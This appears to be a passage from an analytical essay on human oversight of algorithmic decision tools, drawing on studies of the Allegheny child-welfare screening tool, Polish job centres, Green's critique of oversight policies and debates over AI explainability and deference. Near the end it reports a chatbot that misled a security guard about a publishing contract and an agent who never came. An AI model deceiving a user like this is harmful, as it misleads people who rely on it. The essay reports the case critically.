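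Asking officials to explain overrides is also useful because they may reject good recommendations out of habit or prejudice, and a written reason helps a supervisor notice. If the Home Office wants this check without discouraging rejections, it could require equally long reasons for a random sample of acceptances. If it sampled one acceptance in ten, the official with 60 cases and 10 rejections would write five more explanations a day. That would take him half an hour, so the Home Office would have to reduce his caseload to keep him from rushing his other work.

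### The Allegheny child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that authorities will later remove a child from home. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

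For a time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the model's inputs, so staff unknowingly saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff did change their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even when overriding it required approval.

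The staff could tell sound scores from faulty ones without any explanation of the score. They had heard the call, could question the caller and could look up the family's history. If the tool gave a low score to a family whose records showed repeated trouble, they had their own reasons to doubt it.

The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch. A fault in the data feed is unrelated to what makes a case hard for a person, so the staff's errors and the tool's were probably close to independent. If the model had instead correctly processed misleading records, staff reading the same records might have made the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the model's intended output, so their comparison doesn't show how often staff caught correctly calculated scores that misjudged a child's risk.

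For a later study of the same hotline, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed staff. They found that how staff used the score depended on what they knew about the case beyond the model's data, on pressure from the organisation, and on their awareness that the model predicted something different from what they had to decide. A prediction of removal from home over the following two years doesn't directly show whether a child is safe tonight.

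### Why the offices differed

| | Polish job centres | Home Office | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each case | Too little, by clerks' accounts | Not public | Enough to take a call and search records |
| Information besides the tool's | The interview that produced the profile | The case file | The call, the caller's answers and county records |
| Cost of overriding | Fear of supervisors | A written explanation | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
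| What officials did | Changed fewer than 1 profile in 100 | Not public | Departed from wrong scores more often than right ones |

Independent information probably explains much of the difference between Poland and Allegheny. Both gave staff some reason not to override, but only the Allegheny staff regularly learned things that could show a score was wrong. Having to get a supervisor's approval may also discourage overrides less than fearing a supervisor's displeasure. If staff discuss a case with the supervisor anyway, asking for approval adds little work, and she shares the responsibility.

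The three offices compared here differ in many other ways. Call screeners decide about a child's safety, and may feel more responsible for that decision than a clerk who allocates training courses. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure how staff responded to errors only because of an accident. The Polish figures show how many changes were made, but not which ones were right. A fair comparison would need the correct answer in a sample of cases from each office.

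### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, and that the evidence mostly suggests they can't.

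Green also argues that these policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate or biased tool can say that an official makes the final decision. The public then worries less about the tool, and the agency and its supplier escape some of the blame for its mistakes. Wilson and colleagues quote him calling this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

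In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, although its maker kept its workings secret. The score could not determine the sentence, and a written list of its limitations had to accompany it. The judge's discretion therefore helped justify using a score that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine. The court did not ask for evidence that judges who read the list would give the score the right weight.

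Green proposes a two-stage process that puts the burden of proof on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if they were approved.

Under this rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to run a trial before introducing profiling nationally. It might have given clerks files with known mistakes and counted how many they corrected. If they had corrected only about one in 100, the ministry would have had to improve the program, give clerks more time and information, or stop calling them a safeguard. In practice, the figures appeared after the system was already deciding what help people got.

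### The case for keeping individual review

Green's evidence gives more reason to doubt that an official's signature is sufficient protection than to remove the official. In Allegheny, staff reduced the harm from a data fault that no trial before launch would have included, because nobody knew it would happen. A person with her own information may notice a failure that the institution didn't think to test for.

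Review can also reduce racial disparities that the tool would otherwise produce. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of Allegheny decisions with what would have happened if staff had simply followed the tool. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation was 9 percentage points with staff deciding, and would have been 20 if they had followed the tool. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, and the results for predictive accuracy were more mixed.

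People may also want to put their case to someone who can respond. An applicant who explains that an unpaid bill belonged to her former husband gives the official a fact that the model didn't have. The GDPR's right to contest a decision provides for this kind of review, which is more promising than asking the official to look again at the same screen. But it depends on applicants having time, confidence and an explanation they can understand, so it will protect some people much better than others.

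One weakness of Green's second stage is that voters and their representatives may approve a tool that treats an unpopular group badly, and people facing removal from the country usually can't vote there. Public approval is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about the tool's errors or for an individual right to object.

Green accepts human oversight if an agency can show that it works, so an agency can combine it with other kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which front-line staff correct individual outputs, other people monitor patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and compliance officers enforce legal duties. The people monitoring patterns could have found the Allegheny fault by comparing displayed scores with recalculated ones, and they might have known where to look from the staff's unusual overrides.

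### Who takes the blame

An oversight role can protect a technology and the organisation behind it by putting the blame on a human operator who had only limited control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Misled by the light, the operators thought the valve was closed and mistakenly reduced the emergency water supply.

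Another of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it by hand. Automation had left crews with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them just after the sensors failed. The pilots are easy to blame because they made the last mistakes.

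An immigration official who accepts a wrong recommendation could be in a similar position. His name is on the decision, and a later inquiry will find that he had the right to reject the recommendation. It may give less weight to the 60 cases he handled each day, or to the form he would have had to fill in to reject it. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

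This doesn't excuse an approver who had an easy check available and the time to make it. The fair test is what a competent person could have done with the same information, time and authority. An investigator can apply it only if the organisation kept records of what was on her screen, how many cases she had that day, and what happened to colleagues who said no.

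## Whether the person needs to be informed at all

It is unfair to blame an official for approving a recommendation he didn't understand unless understanding it was part of his job. Some philosophers think understanding often needn't be part of the job. They argue that once a tool has proved more reliable than the people who use it, a doctor can serve her patients well by following it without knowing why it is right.

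### The case from accuracy

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

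In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) discusses the philosopher Alex John London's conclusion that doctors shouldn't put explainability ahead of accuracy where the underlying causes aren't understood. If a hospital chooses a less accurate tool because its doctors can follow the reasoning, it will miss more disease, and patients will be harmed.

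On this view, a doctor who insists on judging for herself may do harm. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London warns that professionals routinely overestimate how well they make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods. Suppose a tool answers 95 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and a doctor overrides it 10 times. If she corrects two of its five errors but replaces eight right answers with wrong ones, she lowers accuracy from 95% to 89%. This might be worthwhile if the two errors would have been fatal, but a hospital can't assume that overriding is the safe choice. Nor can it assume that overriding does harm, since staff at the Allegheny hotline departed from faulty scores more often than from sound ones.

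In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that studying a model's internal workings can reveal dangerous flaws, but argue that it is a fallacy to make such understanding the decisive condition for using the model. A surgeon's licence depends on examinations, supervised practice and results, not on a theory of how her brain reaches decisions, and a regulator can take it away. Understanding a model's internals also may not be enough to fix it. In one clinical test they cite, researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal representations more reliably than the model's answers reflected them, by 53 percentage points.

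Konrad and colleagues would approve a system for one use at a time, and only if it has a defined domain, a way to check its outputs, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route of appeal and agreed triggers for withdrawing it. Doing well on some of these requirements wouldn't make up for lacking another.

This test is stricter than accuracy alone, but an institution could pass parts of it on paper. Each condition is met if the arrangement exists and is adequately documented, so a hospital could name the doctor who has two minutes per scan as the responsible party. Konrad and colleagues would forbid autonomous use of a system whose outputs nobody has a plausible way to check, but they would still allow it to support "a named accountable human". That person would then be relying on their own judgement in the cases where they are least able to tell whether the system's advice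 is right.

### Whether machines face a double standard

A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons don't describe what happened in her brain, and she may be wrong about why she chose it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who demand an account of an AI system's inner workings are asking for something no human decision-maker provides. They quote a researcher who thinks lenders largely decide in the first few seconds, based on how much they like the applicant. A lender who does this can still give a respectable reason afterwards.

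Zerilli and colleagues use the example of Mary, who stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons are enough to explain her decision without mentioning her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should work at a similar level. A House of Lords committee was willing to delay deep neural networks for some uses until developers could produce "thorough explanations". Zerilli and colleagues criticise this position because it could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would gain most from them.

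People may hold machines to a higher standard because they overrate their understanding of one another. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people mistakenly believe they understand how humans make decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation. Their double-standard argument objects only to requiring AI to give more technical explanations than people do, so it doesn't justify the doctor in accepting a recommendation that comes with no reasons.

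There are also good reasons to treat people and machines differently. Human mistakes are fairly familiar, so a colleague's success at a hard task is good evidence that she can do an easier one. Konrad and colleagues point out that this inference often fails for AI. For example, language models can recognise letters but don't reliably count them. A single model may also make decisions for hundreds of institutions, which will then all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred loan officers will have different prejudices.

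Machines also break down in ways that beliefs and desires can't explain. If a faulty sensor causes a crash, engineers need to know about the sensor. In a later paper, Zerilli holds that human-style reasons will often be enough to justify an automated decision, but also considers when people need deeper explanations. Those explanations seem more useful to an engineer or an accident investigator than to a doctor approving a discharge.

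### Whether an accurate system produces accurate decisions

Buijsman replies to the case from accuracy on its own terms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A procedure is justified if it leads to good outcomes often enough.
2. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision.
3. People reject good advice and accept bad advice, so a more accurate system may not lead to more accurate decisions.
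4. Outcomes also depend on finding and correcting mistakes afterwards, which is harder when nobody knows why the system made them.
5. Explanations can help with both problems, so anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want them.

The third step has experimental support, although some of Buijsman's examples are weaker than others. The best is Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, possibly because they spent less time and clicked less. Buijsman also cites an experiment with 758 consultants, in which those using GPT-4 gave answers to a business problem that were 23% worse than those of consultants without it. A short training session made the decline larger (29%, compared with 16% without training). But GPT-4 lacked information that the problem required, so this experiment shows the danger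 of using a system outside its competence, and a defender of validated accuracy would also oppose such use.

Another of his examples seems inconsistent. He reports that participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on fake hotel reviews scored 55.5% without AI and 53.9% with an AI that was right 86% of the time. Yet those participants switched to the right answer in about 30% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. If their errors and the AI's were independent, those switches would have added about 11 points, and giving up every right answer that the AI contradicted would have removed only about 8. The two scores may describe something other than accuracy before and after advice.

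The fifth step is the weakest, as Buijsman recognises. In most experiments he reviews, feature weights and similar explanations did little or nothing to improve how people relied on the system. He replies that people in such studies also couldn't predict what the system would do next. He concludes that the explanations hadn't given them any understanding, so the studies don't show what real understanding would achieve. This is a reasonable point about those explanations, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can attribute any failure to an inadequate explanation. Being able to predict the system's output also wouldn't necessarily help people judge whether it was right.

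He has some positive evidence from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and from a study by Spatola (2024), in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and continued to do so when it began to make more mistakes. This evidence supports explanations that readers can check, which are a much smaller group than explanations in general.

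Buijsman illustrates the problem of correcting mistakes with Tesla's software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause is easy to guess in that case, but subtler errors may be impossible to diagnose from the outputs alone. He concedes that targeted repairs may be "wishful thinking", since developers can often do little except retrain the model.

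Someone who cares only about outcomes could instead conclude from the third step that if people make a good system's results worse, the hospital could remove them from the decision rather than try to inform them. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based argument against an opaque system that still gives better results once it is in use. He doubts that this will happen often when people have to accept or reject an AI's verdict directly.

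His solution is to give AI a different role, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. He describes three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor bases her diagnosis on the test results.
- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently. If either found something suspicious, the patient went for further tests.
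- A health insurer lets an AI system approve claims that score highly. An employee judges the rest without AI help, so only a person can refuse a claim.

These arrangements avoid asking someone to check an answer she has already seen, but she may still rely on the system. A doctor may fail to order a test because the sepsis system didn't suggest it. The insurer's employee knows that the system did not approve any of the claims on her desk, which may make her suspicious of all of them. The insurer presents these claims to employees as complicated cases that need human attention, but it would have to test whether this reduces suspicion.

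### What institutions owe the person affected

Suppose a bank's model is never wrong about who will repay. An applicant the bank refuses may still feel badly treated if nobody will tell her why or listen to her. Several philosophers think she would be right. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should have a chance to speak and present evidence even when the court would reach the right result without it.

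Buijsman discusses Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to use the rules to pursue their goals and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Buijsman also discusses Lazar, who argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify its use. Neither argument depends on the system being inaccurate, so evidence of better outcomes can't refute them.

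Institutions might meet part of this demand without explaining individual outputs. In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) propose that institutions explain a system's goals and provide a measure of how far it achieves them. Loan applicants could then object that a lender's model is designed for profit when it should also consider hardship. But Buijsman points out that this lets people challenge the system as a whole and doesn't help someone who accepts the system but thinks it got her case wrong.

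The procedural case doesn't strictly require the official who signed the refusal to have understood it at the time, because another official could reconsider the application from the beginning and give her own reasons. But somebody has to be able to answer for the decision, and an official who merely approved it can say only that the score was low. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* suggests that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. Such explanations can help, but they may only supply a more acceptable reason than the real one, as with the loan refused because of a postcode.

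Research on oversight mostly studies the official or doctor who uses the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether the person subject to the decision can "understand, question, and reshape" it. A caseworker may catch most of a system's errors while the family she is judging has no say in what counts as a good result.

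Ji is especially concerned with choices about the direction of a life, which people make while still working out what they value. A system may estimate a student's chance of getting a programming job, but it can't predict what she will care about after ten years as a programmer. Presenting one path as the best may make an open question look settled, even if the estimate is accurate and clearly explained. The risk is greatest for people with the fewest other advisers and the least money to recover from a mistake.

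Ji's argument is theoretical, and its opening example only partly supports it. A security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot, which offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance and told him where to meet an agent. Nobody came. The chatbot may well have changed what he hoped for in life, but it also invented facts he could have checked with a publisher.

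### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers debated how to treat experts long before AI. Preemptionists hold that a reliable expert's verdict should replace your own reasons. If your doctor is right more often than you are, letting your own opinion change her answer will probably make it worse. Defenders of total evidence hold that the verdict is a strong reason to be weighed with whatever else you know.

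Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemption is especially tempting with AI because some systems are very accurate at narrow tasks and don't get tired. He also thinks it is especially dangerous. A patient can often ask a human expert what she took into account, or notice that she is hesitating, but an AI system may present a wrong answer exactly as it presents a right one. This is less true of systems that display a well-calibrated confidence score, though a score won't reveal errors the system makes with high confidence.

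Lange would have people defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't use.

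The doctor in the emergency department illustrates the last condition. Her tool estimates a 4% chance of bleeding, or odds of 1 to 24. She knows that the patient takes a blood thinner, which can't be detected from the scan. If the drug triples the odds of bleeding whatever the scan shows, the odds become 1 to 8, or a chance of about 11%. If missing a bleed is ten times as bad as scanning a healthy patient again, she should order another scan when the chance is above one in eleven, or about 9%, so she should order one for this patient. Under strict preemption, she would stay at 4% and discharge him.

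But if the tool had already used his medication record, she would be counting the drug twice, and the right figure would still be 4%. So she has to know what information the tool uses, but not how it combined that information to reach 4%.

Lange acknowledges that few current systems meet his standard for default deference. His account is also closer to preemption than its name suggests, because people simply defer when none of the four conditions applies. That seems sensible for a doctor who has two minutes and can't weigh everything from scratch for each patient, but she has to be good at noticing when one of the conditions does apply.

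### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on whether people can tell in advance where a system will fail. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans. If the errors are scattered at random and look like its other answers, knowing about them doesn't help a doctor choose which scans to reread. But if 24 of them occur among the 60 scans of patients with metal clips from earlier surgery, the tool is wrong on 40% of those scans and less than 3% of the others. A doctor who knows this can reread the scans with clips and accept the rest, without an explanation for any of them.

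A general accuracy figure is a poor substitute for this kind of knowledge. Buijsman describes an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues (2019) in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Even if people had paid more attention to the figure, they would have learned only how often to agree with the model, not which of its predictions to accept.

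It also matters whether the person knows something that the system doesn't. A radiologist who sees only the image that the tool has analysed may have little to add if the tool reads images better than she does. A call screener who has just questioned a neighbour has a lot to add, as does an applicant who can explain an unpaid bill. The argument from accuracy is strongest for narrow, repeated tasks in which the system has all the relevant information and people soon find out what the right answer was, but defenders of human judgement are usually thinking of other tasks.

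An accurate estimate can't settle a choice that depends on values. The doctor's tool can estimate the chance of bleeding, but it can't show that a missed bleed is ten times as bad as another scan. A patient who has left a young child with a neighbour may reasonably accept an 11% risk that another patient would refuse. To choose, he needs to understand the risk and what might happen at home, but probably not how the tool calculated the estimate. A system that recommends "discharge" without showing the estimate makes the choice for the doctor and the patient.

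People can also misuse an accurate prediction if they don't know what it means. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct under usual hospital care, because hospitals often sent those patients straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used the predictions to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in serious danger. To avoid this, she would have needed to know that every score assumed the usual treatment, but she wouldn't have needed an explanation of any particular patient's score.

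In such cases, the approver needs to understand the system's limits: what it predicts, what information it uses and where it tends to fail. A hospital can teach her this before her shift, when she has more than two minutes. But somebody has to discover the limits first, which may involve studying the model's inner workings as well as its results. They also have to keep checking as patients and equipment change. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study to monitor the device after release.
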